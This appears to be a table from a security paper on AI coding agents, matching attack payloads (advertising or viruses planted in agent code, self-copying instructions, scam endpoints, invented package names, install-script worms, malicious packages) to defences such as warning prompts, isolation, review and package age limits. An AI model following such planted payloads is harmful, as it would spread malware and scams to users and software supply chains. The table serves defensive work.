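In the table, "measured" means that an experiment compared results with and without the check. "Argued" means that the case for the check is based on how it works or on what happened in real attacks.

| Payload | While writing | While working | Before merging | At installation or publication | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising in the agent's code | Measured: warning prompt, all payloads pooled | Little help | Argued: behaviour tests | Little help | Argued: corrected version |
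| Virus in the agent's code | Measured: warning prompt, all payloads pooled | Argued: isolation | Argued: behaviour tests | Little help | Argued: corrected version, deleting copies |
| Self-copying instruction | Measured: specific warnings | Measured: container that discards changes | Argued: human review | Little help | Argued: deleting every copy |
| Scam endpoint | Measured: web search with a safety instruction | Argued: network limits | Argued: address checks | Little help | Argued: corrected version |
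| Invented package name | Measured: PackMonitor, for unregistered names | Argued: isolation | Argued: dependency review | Argued: minimum age, approved packages | Argued: removal, inventory |
| Worm in an install script | Little help | Argued: isolation, credential limits | Argued: dependency review | Argued: scripts off, minimum age, staging | Argued: removal, new credentials |
| Malicious package that runs when loaded | Little help | Argued: isolation, network limits | Argued: dependency review, behaviour tests | Argued: minimum age, pinned versions | Argued: removal, inventory, new credentials |
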